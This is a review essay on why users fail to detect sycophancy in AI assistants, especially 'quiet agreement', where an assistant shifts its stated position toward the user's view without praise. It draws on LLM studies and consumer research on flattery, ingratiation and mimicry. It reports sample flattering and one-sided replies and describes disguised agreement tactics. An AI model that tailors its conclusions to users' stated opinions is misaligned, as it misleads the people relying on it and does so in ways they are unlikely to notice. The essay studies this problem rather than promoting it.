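# Why users fail to notice quiet agreement from AI assistants

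## What quiet agreement is and what it takes to notice it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn first from huge collections of text and then from people's ratings of their replies. The assistants' answers often lean towards what the user already thinks, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy and trace partly to those ratings. Most research on sycophancy has measured the models. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the methods in use and found that researchers were not evaluating human perception. Studies of users have appeared since, and they bear on whether people can tell when an assistant is agreeing with them too readily.

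Suppose a user tells an assistant that driverless cars are too risky because the technology can fail and hackers can get into it. A gushing reply might begin "You are absolutely right, and what a thoughtful perspective!" and agree at length. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), an experiment that separated praise from agreement, includes a reply that opens this way. A flat reply would say only that sensors perform badly in poor weather, that the software handles construction zones poorly and that security experts have found alarming vulnerabilities. A steady reply, the one the assistant would give anyone, would list the same problems, add that the cars never get tired or drunk and have done well in testing, and call the evidence mixed.

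The gushing and flat replies are both sycophantic. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user more than the facts or its independent judgement warrant. Flattery is explicit praise of the user or the user's ideas, and only the gushing reply contains any. The flat reply is an example of quiet agreement, in which the assistant moves its stated position towards the user's view because the user expressed it, without praising the user or their ideas.

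Definitions of sycophancy differ. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) limits it to cases where a model changes a factual answer in response to a user's opinion. This definition allows clean measurement but leaves out questions about driverless cars, where reasonable people weigh the same facts differently. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift towards it, and some loss in the quality of the judgement. The last condition matters because much adaptation is harmless, such as dropping jargon for a beginner.

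Quiet agreement can also be partial, and much of it probably is. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will collapse and tells a hopeful boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". The employee has moved towards the boss's view without endorsing it.

### The missing conversation

Nothing in the flat reply marks it as sycophantic. An honest assistant that had looked into driverless cars and found them too dangerous could have written the same words. The reply is quiet agreement because, in a different conversation, the assistant listed the benefits of driverless cars to a user who called them a triumph. Sun and Wang set up an assistant to behave this way by telling it to avoid praise, dwell only on the risks with a sceptic and emphasise only the benefits with a supporter. In a sample transcript,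 the assistant tells an enthusiast that "Available data supports your observation", which on its own sounds like a report on the data.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, call sycophancy "at its core, a counterfactual phenomenon". Calling a model sycophantic means claiming that the same model, given the same content, would have produced a different output if the user had taken a different stance. They exclude changes that follow new evidence or a compelling argument, since a rational adviser should respond to those. The problem arises when the answer changes even though the user has added only conviction, such as "I'm certain".

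Suppose an assistant tells a sceptic there is a 70% chance that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and tells an enthusiast, who has offered no different evidence, that the chance is 40%. The 30-point gap shows that the user's opinion influences the answer, but not which of the two answers shifted. If a user with no stated opinion would also have heard 40%, only the sceptic's answer was skewed. Measuring how far either answer shifted therefore requires a third conversation, with a user who states no opinion. The sceptic sees only the 70% figure and has no other answer to compare it with.

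The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Botas and colleagues score how far a model's expressed belief shifts with the user's, on a scale where 20 means it shifts about a fifth as far. In August 2026, the current flagship models ranged from essentially zero, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Those scores are for conversational questions, and every model scored higher when the user set a task that took the claim for granted. Users therefore can't rely on a general belief about how much chatbots agree with them, because the amount depends on the model and the kind of request.

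Users can check for quiet agreement by holding a second conversation to compare with the first. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, read Reddit discussions and found people posing as somebody else, rewording a question to hide their preference, or putting it to a rival chatbot. Researchers do something similar more systematically with paired tests, which put the same question to a model with different opinions attached. But a user has to be suspicious already to go to this trouble. A single conversation offers a clue only when the assistant takes a position before the user gives an opinion, so that an attentive reader can see the position change. Even then, the reader has to decide whether the assistant changed its position to please the user or because the user's argument was good.

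Users can notice praise within a single conversation. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define praise as positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performances or products, and a reader can point to the sentence that contains it. Judging whether the praise is excessive also requires context, since congratulating someone for working out 5 + 5 is kind if they are a small child but absurd if they are a mathematics professor. Users generally have some idea of how hard they tried and how good they are, so they already have much of that context.

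Visible praise is not obvious to everyone, though. When two of the researchers independently sorted 1,909 sentences into types of praise or none, their agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same study found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the other two models in between. The rate varied widely by subject, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. A user who treats gushing as the sign of a sycophantic assistant would get no warning from most of these replies, whether or not the assistant was changing its opinions to match the user's.

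### Two behaviours inside the model

The inner workings of the models give a further reason to keep praise and agreement apart. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, gave language models sums and simple factual questions with a user's claim attached, for example that 18 − 12 is 5. They kept only the questions that a model got right when nobody offered an opinion, so echoing a wrong answer could not simply be due to not knowing the right one. Then they compared the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text) for replies that echoed a false claim, echoed a true claim or contained praise. The average activation with a behaviour minus the average without it gives a direction for that behaviour. Adding that direction to the activations while the model runs should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken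 the behaviour.

Pushing a model along the direction for one behaviour had a fairly selective effect on that behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, pushing along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, and changed the other behaviours by at most about 1 point. Pushing on praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. The effect was less selective in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where a 38.8-point change in praise came with a 7.9-point change among the other behaviours.

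There is less evidence on praise than on agreement. The researchers wrote the praise into the replies themselves, and their later tests, which used more natural conversations, covered only agreement. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the answer is wrong, so their definition covers only part of quiet agreement. They also didn't show how users perceive either behaviour. Their findings do suggest that a developer could train an assistant to stop giving compliments without making it agree any less, so that it would still agree but in a flat reply.

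Agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one can look identical on the page. In Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement differ in the model's activations, which the user doesn't see. Their activation directions are nearly the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction), but close to perpendicular by layer 25, at about 0.07.

### What people know about persuasion

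A user can notice that an assistant is pleasant without becoming wary of it. The usual account of how people move from noticing to wariness comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) criticised theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders. In their model, the target of a persuasion attempt draws on topic knowledge (what she knows about the subject), agent knowledge (what she believes about the persuader) and persuasion knowledge (what she believes about how and why people try to influence others, and how to respond). The driverless-car sceptic has some facts about the cars, a rough idea of what chatbots are for and what their makers want, and a lifetime's experience of compliments.

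The most relevant part of the model here is the change of meaning, in which people hear a remark differently once they recognise it as a tactic. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, illustrate this with a restaurant whose hygiene grade is missing from a review site. Someone who has no thoughts about why a business might omit its grade assumes a glitch, while someone who does concludes that the restaurant has something to hide. Similarly, a user may at first hear "What a thoughtful perspective" as a judgement of her thinking. If she comes to suspect an ulterior motive, meaning a self-interested reason for the remark other than its being true or kind, she hears it as evidence mostly about the assistant rather than her thinking.

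The model does not imply that suspicion follows. Isaac and Grayson, in *Beyond Skepticism*, report four studies in which using persuasion knowledge could make people find a persuader more credible. Vennemeyer and colleagues, summarising earlier work in their study of praise, write that users generally do not perceive praise from AI as strategically motivated. A user may therefore notice a compliment from an assistant and take it for politeness.

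Quiet agreement looks even harder for persuasion knowledge to catch, because the flat reply contains no phrase that people have learned to associate with attempts to persuade them. It also has an innocent explanation, which is that the user was right. Gurney and colleagues give a reason for caution about this argument, because they found that conversation can make people more suspicious. When information was missing from a dialogue, including one with the Google Assistant, people judged the product or service more harshly and were more likely to remember the gap than when it was missing from an ordinary listing. But in the kind of exchange they describe, a diner asks about the hygiene grade and isn't told what it is. The sceptic who receives the flat reply never asked about the benefits of driverless cars, and so has no unanswered question to wonder about.

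### From noticing to reporting

Four steps separate an assistant's agreement from a user's complaint about it. Noticing means realizing that the assistant's position follows your own. Attribution means explaining the agreement, such as "my argument was good" or "the company wants me to keep chatting". Discounting means giving the agreement less weight as evidence because of its suspected cause. Reporting means telling someone about it in a survey, a rating or a public complaint.

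It is tempting to treat these as one thing called awareness, but each can fail while the others hold up. A user may know all about chatbots that please their customers, and be ready to distrust one, yet miss the movement because she saw only her own conversation. Another sees the assistant come round to his side and credits his own eloquence. Noticing has worked there and attribution has gone wrong. (He may even be correct, if he brought a new argument.)

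Discounting can fail even when both of those succeed. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that praise from computers affects people's feelings, trust and evaluations even when they recognise it as insincere. The same may not hold for agreement, but recognising a remark as insincere doesn't necessarily cancel its effect. Users may also notice flattery without reporting it. Noshin and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had learned to skip the compliments and advised others to ignore them too. Someone who deals with flattery that way has little reason to complain to the developer.

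The later steps can also happen without the earlier ones. Someone who distrusts every chatbot discounts replies that quietly agree with them and replies that don't, without noticing anything about either kind. Survey respondents may also call chatbots sycophantic only because they have read that they are.

This limits what any single measurement can support. Asking people whether the assistant adjusted its opinions to match theirs measures whether they noticed and are willing to say so. Asking whether it was pretending in order to please them measures attribution. Neither question measures discounting, which would show in how much more confident they became in their own view. A general rating of trust is a poor substitute, since people can trust an assistant's command of facts while giving its agreement little weight. The number of complaints depends on all four steps, so a low number doesn't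 show which of them failed.

The claim under test is that, within a single conversation, people are less likely to notice an assistant shifting towards their view when its tone is flat than when the shift comes with praise, and that they therefore discount the flat-toned agreement less. Testing this requires assistants that shift and assistants that hold their position, each with and without praise. The steady assistants are needed for comparison because some people will call any civil chatbot agreeable. If users can tell a shifting assistant from a steady one just as well in a flat tone as in a flattering one, the part about noticing is false. If they miss the shift more often in a flat tone but give that agreement no more weight than flattering agreement, the part about discounting is false, and going unnoticed does not make quiet agreement more harmful than flattery.

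## When customers suspect a flattering salesperson

Consumer psychologists were studying suspicion of flattery long before chatbots could hold a conversation, mostly in experiments involving shop clerks and sunglasses. Their findings bear on one half of the claim, that praise puts people on their guard. Agreeing in a flat tone helps an assistant avoid suspicion only where gushing would have caused it, so it matters whether praise raises suspicion reliably or only in some circumstances.

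### Motive and spare attention

Shoppers know that clerks pay compliments to make sales, yet they often take a compliment at face value. To explain this, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* that people use what they know about persuasion only once they suspect that a particular remark is meant to persuade them. Whether a shopper becomes suspicious depends on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind (accessibility) and how much attention she can spare to work out why the clerk made the remark (cognitive capacity).

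Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* gives the reasoning behind the proposal. People judge each other in two stages. They first form an automatic impression from the behaviour itself, so a clerk who says something nice seems nice. They may then correct that impression, as when a shopper remembers that the clerk wants the sale and judges him less favourably. The correction takes effort, and a shopper with too much else to think about may never make it.

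Campbell and Kirmani varied accessibility by changing when the clerk flattered the customer. A clerk has an obvious reason to compliment a customer before she pays, and much less reason afterwards. To test capacity, they compared targets, who were busy with their side of the exchange, with observers, who only had to follow it. When the flattery came before the purchase, both targets and observers suspected the clerk and judged him less sincere. When it came afterwards, targets trusted him more than observers did. Suspicious thoughts statistically accounted for the differences in how sincere people found the clerk.

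Further results support the idea that thinking of a motive is the crucial step. Busy targets grew more suspicious when something unrelated to the shop had already made them think about persuasion motives. Getting observers to think about something other than persuasion could stop them from suspecting the clerk, even though they had attention to spare. Reminding people of motives raised suspicion, but reminding them of persuasion tactics did not. Apparently, knowing that flattery is a trick doesn't make customers suspicious unless they also think about what the clerk stands to gain.

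The observers were more suspicious, but that doesn't make them better judges. Suspicion helps when the flatterer is insincere but is unfair to him when he means it. A compliment given after the sale may well be sincere, and the observers who doubted it had little evidence that it wasn't.

### Compliments after the sale

Real shoppers were less forgiving of compliments that came after the sale. In a study published in 2007 as *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion*, Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke ran a sunglasses kiosk in the student union of the University of British Columbia. Lorraine Chan describes the procedure in *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006). The participants were 102 students, 37 men and 65 women. Clerks told some of them before they paid that they had picked "a great pair of sunglasses" that looked good and really suited them. Others heard the same lines after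 paying, and a comparison group got ordinary chat without compliments. The buyers then answered questions about whether and when the clerk had flattered them, and how trustworthy they found the clerk.

Students distrusted the clerk even when the compliments came after they had paid. The researchers call this a sinister attribution error, which means reading a bad motive into behaviour without good reason. In an interview about the study in *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007), Darke described the reaction as consumers' default. On this view, shoppers become suspicious when a clerk compliments them, without stopping to consider what the clerk has to gain.

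The kiosk result doesn't establish that by itself. A clerk still gains after the sale if the customer keeps the sunglasses and comes back for another pair, so a shopper who reasoned quickly about the clerk's motives could arrive at the same distrust. The questionnaire also went only to people who had bought a pair, so it would have missed any shoppers whom an early compliment had driven away. Their absence would make early and late flattery look more alike than they were.

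*Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), the thesis that preceded the kiosk paper, suggests that the setting affects how people respond to flattery. People who read a scenario took some account of when the flattery occurred, though they judged the late compliment more harshly than the situation warranted. Shoppers in a field experiment were even less likely to consider the timing and responded only to whether the clerk had flattered them.

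Some of the apparent conflict with Campbell and Kirmani comes from different comparison groups. They compared the customer with an observer, while the kiosk study compared flattered customers with customers who heard no compliments. A customer flattered after paying can trust the clerk more than an observer does and still trust him less than she would have without the compliment. But the findings do conflict on whether the timing of the compliment matters to the customer herself. Campbell and Kirmani found that it did, while in the kiosk study it hardly seemed to.

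Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, found that whether customers suspect a flattering salesperson depends on who the customers are. They asked 161 undergraduates to imagine buying sunglasses from a clerk who flattered them either before or after the purchase. Some of the students had worked in sales. Before reading the scenario, a third of this group listed five things they used to do at work, a third listed five things they did as shoppers, and the rest listed nothing. All the students then rated their willingness to deal with the clerk again on a scale from 1 to 7.

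| Participants | Flattery before paying | Flattery after paying |
|---|---|---|
| No sales experience | 3.57 | 3.53 |
| Sales experience, no list | 3.51 | 4.37 |
| Sales experience, listed what they did at work | 3.14 | 4.12 |
| Sales experience, listed what they did as shoppers | 3.56 | 3.43 |

Former clerks were more willing to return to a clerk whose compliment came too late to help him, unless they had just been thinking of themselves as shoppers. Students without sales experience gave the same rating whether the compliment came early or late. Each group had only about 20 people, so the exact differences are unreliable, but a later online study with 756 participants found the same basic pattern. In that study, people without sales experience gave ratings of 4.43 for early flattery and 4.49 for late flattery.

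The students noticed the difference in motive. When asked whether the clerk had tried to influence their purchase, they gave average ratings of 5.59 out of 7 for the early compliment and 4.13 for the late one, and the gap did not differ reliably between people with and without sales experience. Ordinary shoppers therefore saw that one clerk was trying harder to sell them something, but they were no more reluctant to go back to him than to the other. The scenario had no clerk who withheld compliments, so the equal ratings could mean that shoppers were indifferent to both compliments rather than suspicious of both. Suspicion seems more likely, because ordinary shoppers rated both clerks about as low as former clerks rated the one with the obvious motive.

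Main and colleagues attributed the former clerks' discernment to their ability to see the exchange from the clerk's side. In the online study, some participants first read a shop sign that invited customers to imagine a day in the life of an employee called Pat. Among sign readers without sales experience, willingness to return was 4.92 for the late compliment and 4.29 for the early one. However, the evidence that the sign helped this group in particular is weak, because its effect did not differ significantly between people with and without sales experience (p = 0.13).

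Trust in a salesperson also depends on the customer's personality. *Rose-colored glasses* describes a study by Wilson and Darke (2012) in which people who believe the world is just trusted salespeople more than other people did, but only after making a purchase. If customers are suspicious of salespeople by default, some stop being suspicious after they buy.

### Liking a flatterer you don't believe

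Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested whether a compliment still works on people who see through it. They used plainly insincere flattery, a printed leaflet in which a department store complimented readers on their fashion sense. Their university's summary, HKUST (2010), distinguishes two reactions. The explicit attitude is the reader's considered judgment, which discounts the compliment because the store obviously wants her business. The implicit attitude is her automatic warm response to being praised.

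In one experiment, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had unlimited time. The hurried group judged the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. This fits the idea that people form a first impression quickly and correct it more slowly, since the five-second limit left little time to correct it.

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. According to the researchers, the considered verdict had become harder to recall by then, while the warm feeling lasted. But people's memories of both leaflets would also have faded over three days, and the coupon figures alone can't rule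 out that this affected their choices in some other way.

In a third experiment, reading about the store's faults, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes, lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their implicit attitude. Participants who had written about one of their own good qualities before seeing the leaflet showed less implicit warmth toward the store. This further supports the explanation that flattery works by appealing to people's wish to think well of themselves, since these participants had just satisfied that wish.

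*Sincere praise and flattery* found a similar split in an experiment where faces on a screen praised the participants. People could tell flattery from sincere praise and rated the flattery as less reliable. Compared with a control condition, flattery still made them happier and made them like the face more. Sincere praise made faces more likeable than flattery did, but the difference was smaller among people who liked praise more (a correlation of −0.42).

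These findings complicate the idea that flattery is the safer kind of sycophancy because people see through it. People who see through it still keep some of their goodwill toward the flatterer, which could bring a user back to an assistant whose compliments she doesn't believe. But liking a flatterer doesn't have to mean believing the flattery. Chan and Sengupta measured how people felt about a store and which coupon they took, so their results don't show whether anyone left with a higher opinion of their own dress sense.

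### The person flattered and the bystander

Campbell and Kirmani attributed the gap between targets and observers to attention, while Roos Vonk, in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), attributed it to vanity. A compliment raises the self-esteem of the person who receives it, so she has a reason to believe it and to like whoever gave it. A bystander gets nothing from the compliment, questions whether it is sincere and thinks less of the flatterer than the target does.

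The two explanations suggest different remedies. If targets are too distracted to notice flattery, giving them time to think or reminding them of the clerk's motive should make them as suspicious as anyone else. If they are vain, they may use the extra time to think of reasons they deserved the compliment. There is some support for each explanation. Busy targets became more suspicious when motives were brought to mind, so vanity does not block suspicion altogether. But the leaflet had less effect on people who had already thought about their own merits, which a shortage of attention doesn't explain. Probably both play a part, to degrees that depend on how much the compliment matters to the person.

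In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who saw someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. These observers could view the flatterer positively on reflection, but their immediate reaction was unfavourable because they compared themselves with the person praised. A summary of the work (HKUST, 2016) attributes this reaction to envy, which was stronger when the flattered customer resembled the observer. Onlookers can also judge the person flattered harshly. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2024), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, argue that leaders risk looking naïve when others see them reward a flatterer.

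An observer's suspicion is therefore a poor estimate of what the target should have noticed, and a worse one of what she did notice. In chatbot research, someone who reads a transcript of another person's conversation with an assistant is also a bystander, with attention to spare and no stake in the compliments. If the assistant seems obviously fawning to that reader, this is weak evidence that it was obvious to the user, who usually has the conversation alone.

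### How far the results generalise

In a meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi pooled the research on what people do with their knowledge of persuasion. They report that most results show this knowledge leads people to resist or otherwise cope with attempts to persuade them, and to think less well of what marketers do. The findings vary considerably, so no single figure for the size of the effect would carry over safely from one setting to another. The effect can also depend heavily on the audience. In the sunglasses scenario, moving the compliment from before the purchase to after it changed the ratings of former clerks by 0.86 points on a 7-point scale, and those of people without sales experience by 0.04.

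Sponsorship disclosures tell people about a commercial motive outright. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers and found that disclosure made people think less of the brand and find the content less credible. That fits the importance Campbell and Kirmani gave to motives, since readers don't have to infer a motive they've been told about. The finding doesn't show that readers would have thought of the motive unprompted.

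The average may also overstate how sceptical people are. *Priming Skepticism* points out that studies have often used sceptical materials to get people thinking about persuasion. Someone who has just read about advertisers' tricks will probably judge the next advertisement more harshly, but that reaction comes partly from what they read. People also know of persuasion tactics they trust, which helps explain the exceptions Isaac and Grayson found. A user who thinks hard about why an assistant complimented her might decide it was encouraging her, as a good teacher would.

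### From the shop to the chatbot

Users seem less likely to suspect flattery from an AI assistant than from a salesperson. Shoppers know that a clerk may well be on commission, whereas an assistant earns nothing from a compliment. The company behind it may gain if the user keeps her subscription, but that gain is distant and goes to someone outside the conversation. Part of the cause lies in training, which doesn't resemble any motive people know from shops. Users are also often busy. Someone who asks about a contract or a rash is reading for help with that problem and has little attention left for the assistant's tone.

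Warning users that chatbots flatter people might help less than reminding them what the chatbots' makers stand to gain, because people in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments grew suspicious when they thought about motives. Users also have little experience comparable to the sales work many shoppers have done, since very few users have trained a language model.

In the kiosk study, however, shoppers distrusted a compliment even when it could no longer help make the sale. If praise alone makes people suspicious, they would suspect a flattering chatbot even though it earns no commission. But shoppers have learned to be wary of salespeople in particular. In a 2003 Ipsos-Reid survey cited in Lorraine Chan's article, only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics. The same compliment might not arouse suspicion if it came from a source with a better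 reputation.

Older experiments suggest that people were fairly relaxed about flattery from computers. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether flattery from a machine works as it does from a human by giving 41 people one of three types of feedback during a task they shared with a computer. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a review of this work, reports that people flattered by a computer liked it more and performed better than people who got criticism or no feedback. In a later trivia-game study by Eun-Ju Lee, a computer's compliments improved participants' impression of it and their rating of its performance, even though they knew it could be wrong. In another experiment the review describes, only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's. This contrasts with the shoppers, whom familiarity with selling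 had made more discerning.

Those programs had nothing to sell, so they resemble an AI assistant more than a shop clerk does, but they were far cruder than current assistants. People also don't always treat a computer like a person. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz report an experiment in which participants held a structured conversation by text and behaved differently with computers than with people. The shop results can therefore suggest what to test in chatbots, but they can't show how suspicious people are of a chatbot's compliments.

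The experiments reveal even less about quiet agreement, because they varied flattery and motive but never varied agreement separately. The kiosk clerk's remark about a great pair of sunglasses both praised the customer's choice and agreed with it. No experiment compared this with a neutral endorsement, such as a remark that the lenses block ultraviolet light. The closest test is another field experiment in Main's thesis, in which a negative evaluation came before the flattery. A clerk who is willing to criticise should seem more independent, and later compliments more believable, but shoppers responded only slightly more positively.

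A neutral endorsement would remove the compliment, which kiosk shoppers seem to have reacted to, but the clerk would still earn a commission. An assistant that quietly agrees gives no compliment and has no visible commission, so there is good reason to expect its users to suspect very little. But much of this also applies to a flattering assistant, which is a problem for the claim under test. If users see no motive behind the flattering assistant's praise and have no attention to spare for finding one, they may not suspect it much more than the neutral one, and a flat tone would then do little to reduce suspicion.

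## Agreement and imitation as influence between people

The sunglasses clerk's remark mixed praise with agreement, but psychologists who study how people win favour have treated them as separate tactics since at least 1964, when Edward E. Jones published *Ingratiation*. Ingratiation means trying to make a particular person like you, usually because that person controls something you want. Jones's tactics included compliments, opinion conformity (voicing views that match the target's) and presenting yourself in a good light. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) traces the idea of AI sycophancy to this research.

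Jones recognised that people who ingratiate themselves often reveal their motive. When an employee's promotion depends on one manager, he has a strong reason to please her, which gives her a reason to doubt his sincerity. Ingratiation is less effective when its purpose is obvious, so it works worst for the people who need it most. Researchers call this the ingratiator's dilemma. The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper, describes high-status people as being on the alert for insincere flattery.

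Agreement seems to offer a way round the dilemma. JoVE, which publishes teaching videos on science, describes ingratiators who agree with the target on important issues and avoid suspicion by disagreeing on minor ones. An assistant would do much the same if it corrected one of the driverless-car sceptic's accident figures and then endorsed her conclusion. Compliments also have to avoid suspicion, and they work best when they are specific, restrained and aimed at something the target wants to be good at but isn't sure about.

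Compliments might escape scrutiny just as easily, because, as Jones noted, the target enjoys them and the ingratiator may half believe them himself.

In Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of the ingratiator's performance and a larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effects depended on the tactic, how transparent it seemed, and whether the person judging was the target or an observer. Laboratory studies found much larger effects than field studies, but the setting no longer predicted the result once the analysis controlled for transparency. Perhaps colleagues who know each other can tell more easily when someone wants something.

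These results support Jones's point about plain purposes, but they don't show which tactic people spot more readily. If compliments earn more liking than agreement, people may enjoy them more, even if they also see through them more often. A fair comparison would keep the speaker, the target and the favour the same and change only the tactic. In *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context* (Hamilton, 1983), communication students read a text in which someone used opinion conformity, flattery or self-enhancement, after a message that made ingratiation seem either likely or unlikely. But these students were bystanders, and their judgements are a poor guide to what a target would miss.

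### Flattery and agreement in the boardroom

Senior executives often use both tactics. They have reason to win one another's favour, because seats on other companies' boards often depend on a recommendation from someone already in the circle. In *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom*, Stern and Westphal (2010) used interviews with 42 directors of large US firms to identify forms of influence that the target was less likely to recognise.

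Some of the tactics disguised praise. An executive could frame a compliment as a request for advice by asking a colleague how he had pulled off a strategy so well. She could say she didn't want to embarrass him before complimenting him, or praise him to his friends so that he would hear about it. Other tactics disguised agreement. She could argue with him for a while before agreeing, or learn his opinions from a mutual acquaintance and then voice them as her own. She could also mention shared values or affiliations before flattering him or agreeing with him.

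People who want a favour sometimes disguise their agreement by arguing first, which they wouldn't need to do if agreement were naturally hard to see. Powerful people apparently know that instant agreement from someone who wants a favour is worth little. Chatbot users may be less wary because they don't think of themselves as having favours to give.

Learning someone's opinions from a third party is particularly clever because the target never told the executive what he thought, so her agreement looks independent. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could give the same impression by agreeing with an opinion the user has forgotten mentioning.

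*The Role of Flattery in Boardroom Appointments*, published by strategy+business, reports that executives who ingratiated themselves were more likely to win board seats, regardless of merit. Mays, in an article for the Kellogg School of Management, writes that flattery worked only if the target did not recognise that the flatterer was seeking a favour. Management Issues reports that executives from upper-class families were more sophisticated ingratiators than those from middle- or working-class families, and that Stern and Westphal saw a similar advantage for people who had worked in law, politics or sales.

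A board seat is still an indirect measure of what the target noticed. A director might see through an agreeable colleague and recommend him anyway because he makes meetings easier. The broader results on ingratiation also don't separate agreement from praise. The same two researchers' 2006 study, *The Other Pathway To The Boardroom*, surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies and counted flattery, opinion conformity and favours together as ingratiation. Their later study, which Emerald Publishing summarises, followed 760 directors for two years, during which 169 gained a seat at a company where a fellow director was chief executive or served on the nominating committee. The study controlled for friendship, management experience and social status, so friendship alone probably doesn't explain the link between ingratiation and appointments. But the link could still be due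 entirely to either flattery or agreement.

### Copied movements

Mimicry experiments come closer to measuring noticing, because researchers usually ask participants afterwards whether they realised someone was copying them. *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023) reviews this work. In the landmark 1999 study, a research assistant copied people's gestures and posture during a 15-minute conversation about pictures. The people she copied liked her more and found the conversation smoother than people who were not copied. However, an assistant may also smile more or change her tone of voice while copying someone, so it's hard to be sure that the copying made the difference.

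Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, used a computer to copy people's head movements. Jarrett (2005) describes the procedure in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*. Sixty-nine students wore a virtual-reality helmet and watched a digital head and shoulders talk for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of them, the figure repeated their own head movements four seconds later, while for the rest it repeated the previous participant's. Students found the figure more persuasive and more likeable when it copied them.

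Eight students noticed the copying, and Bailenson and Yee left them out of the analysis. The figure copied only about half of the 69 students, so nearly a quarter of those it copied noticed. Describing participants' "inability to explicitly detect the mimicry", as the researchers do, is therefore too strong. Excluding the eight also makes the comparison less fair, because it removed the most observant members of the mimicked group but not of the control group.

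The delay before a movement is copied affects how many people notice the mimicry. In an earlier pilot that Wicher and colleagues describe, people met two figures in a virtual room and knew that one was controlled by a computer that copied their head movements. They picked out the human-controlled figure only 60% of the time, and found the mimic easiest to identify when the delay was one second. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, found a similar pattern among people who had not been warned. At a one-second delay, 11 of 36 noticed, compared with 1 of 26 at three seconds.

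Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) found in *Detecting digital chameleons* that people were more likely to notice the copying when a figure moved like their reflection than when it copied them without the mirror reversal or shifted the movement to a different axis. In another of their experiments, people tried to tell a human partner from a computer using a very limited signal. They did worse than chance when the computer copied them, so the copying seems to have led them to mistake the machine for a person.

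About 11% of participants in the 2008 work noticed that the figure was copying their head movements. According to Wicher and colleagues, those who noticed found it less warm and less trustworthy, but still rated it well on informativeness and on how much they agreed with it. If the same happened with copied opinions, a user who caught an assistant agreeing too readily might like it less without giving its agreement any less weight. But the people who noticed may already have differed from the others, for example in being warier of the figure.

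Mimicry has not reliably won people over. Hale and Hamilton preregistered their second study, in which the figures copied people after a three-second delay. Eight of 48 people noticed the copying, and it had no significant effect on how much the 40 who did not notice liked or trusted the figures. Wicher and colleagues count seven papers on mimicry by virtual humans or robots, of which three found benefits, two had mixed results and two found no benefit. In one of the seven, people responded well to a robot that copied their head movements and also praised them, but a robot that only copied them did not do clearly better than one that did neither.

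Copied movements are also an imperfect stand-in for copied opinions. People seldom keep track of their own nods, whereas a user knows what opinion she has just typed and might easily recognise it when the assistant repeats it. But a matching opinion is weaker evidence of copying. If a figure nods whenever she does, copying is the likely explanation. An assistant's opinion always follows hers because she spoke first, and the two may match simply because she was right. Wicher and colleagues similarly point out that timing usually reveals who copied a movement, but two people who share a taste may have had it before they met.

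People dislike copying when they know it is deliberate. In studies that Wicher and colleagues describe, adults and children as young as five or six disliked people who deliberately copied their drawings, and consumers wanted to dispose of or exchange a product, such as a perfume, if someone they knew had deliberately copied their use of it. Yet people in another experiment judged someone who shared 75% of their preferences in art more likeable and trustworthy than someone who differed on 75%. People's reaction to a match may depend on whether they attribute it to copying or coincidence, but Wicher and colleagues found that controlled studies of shared preferences had not compared the two directly.

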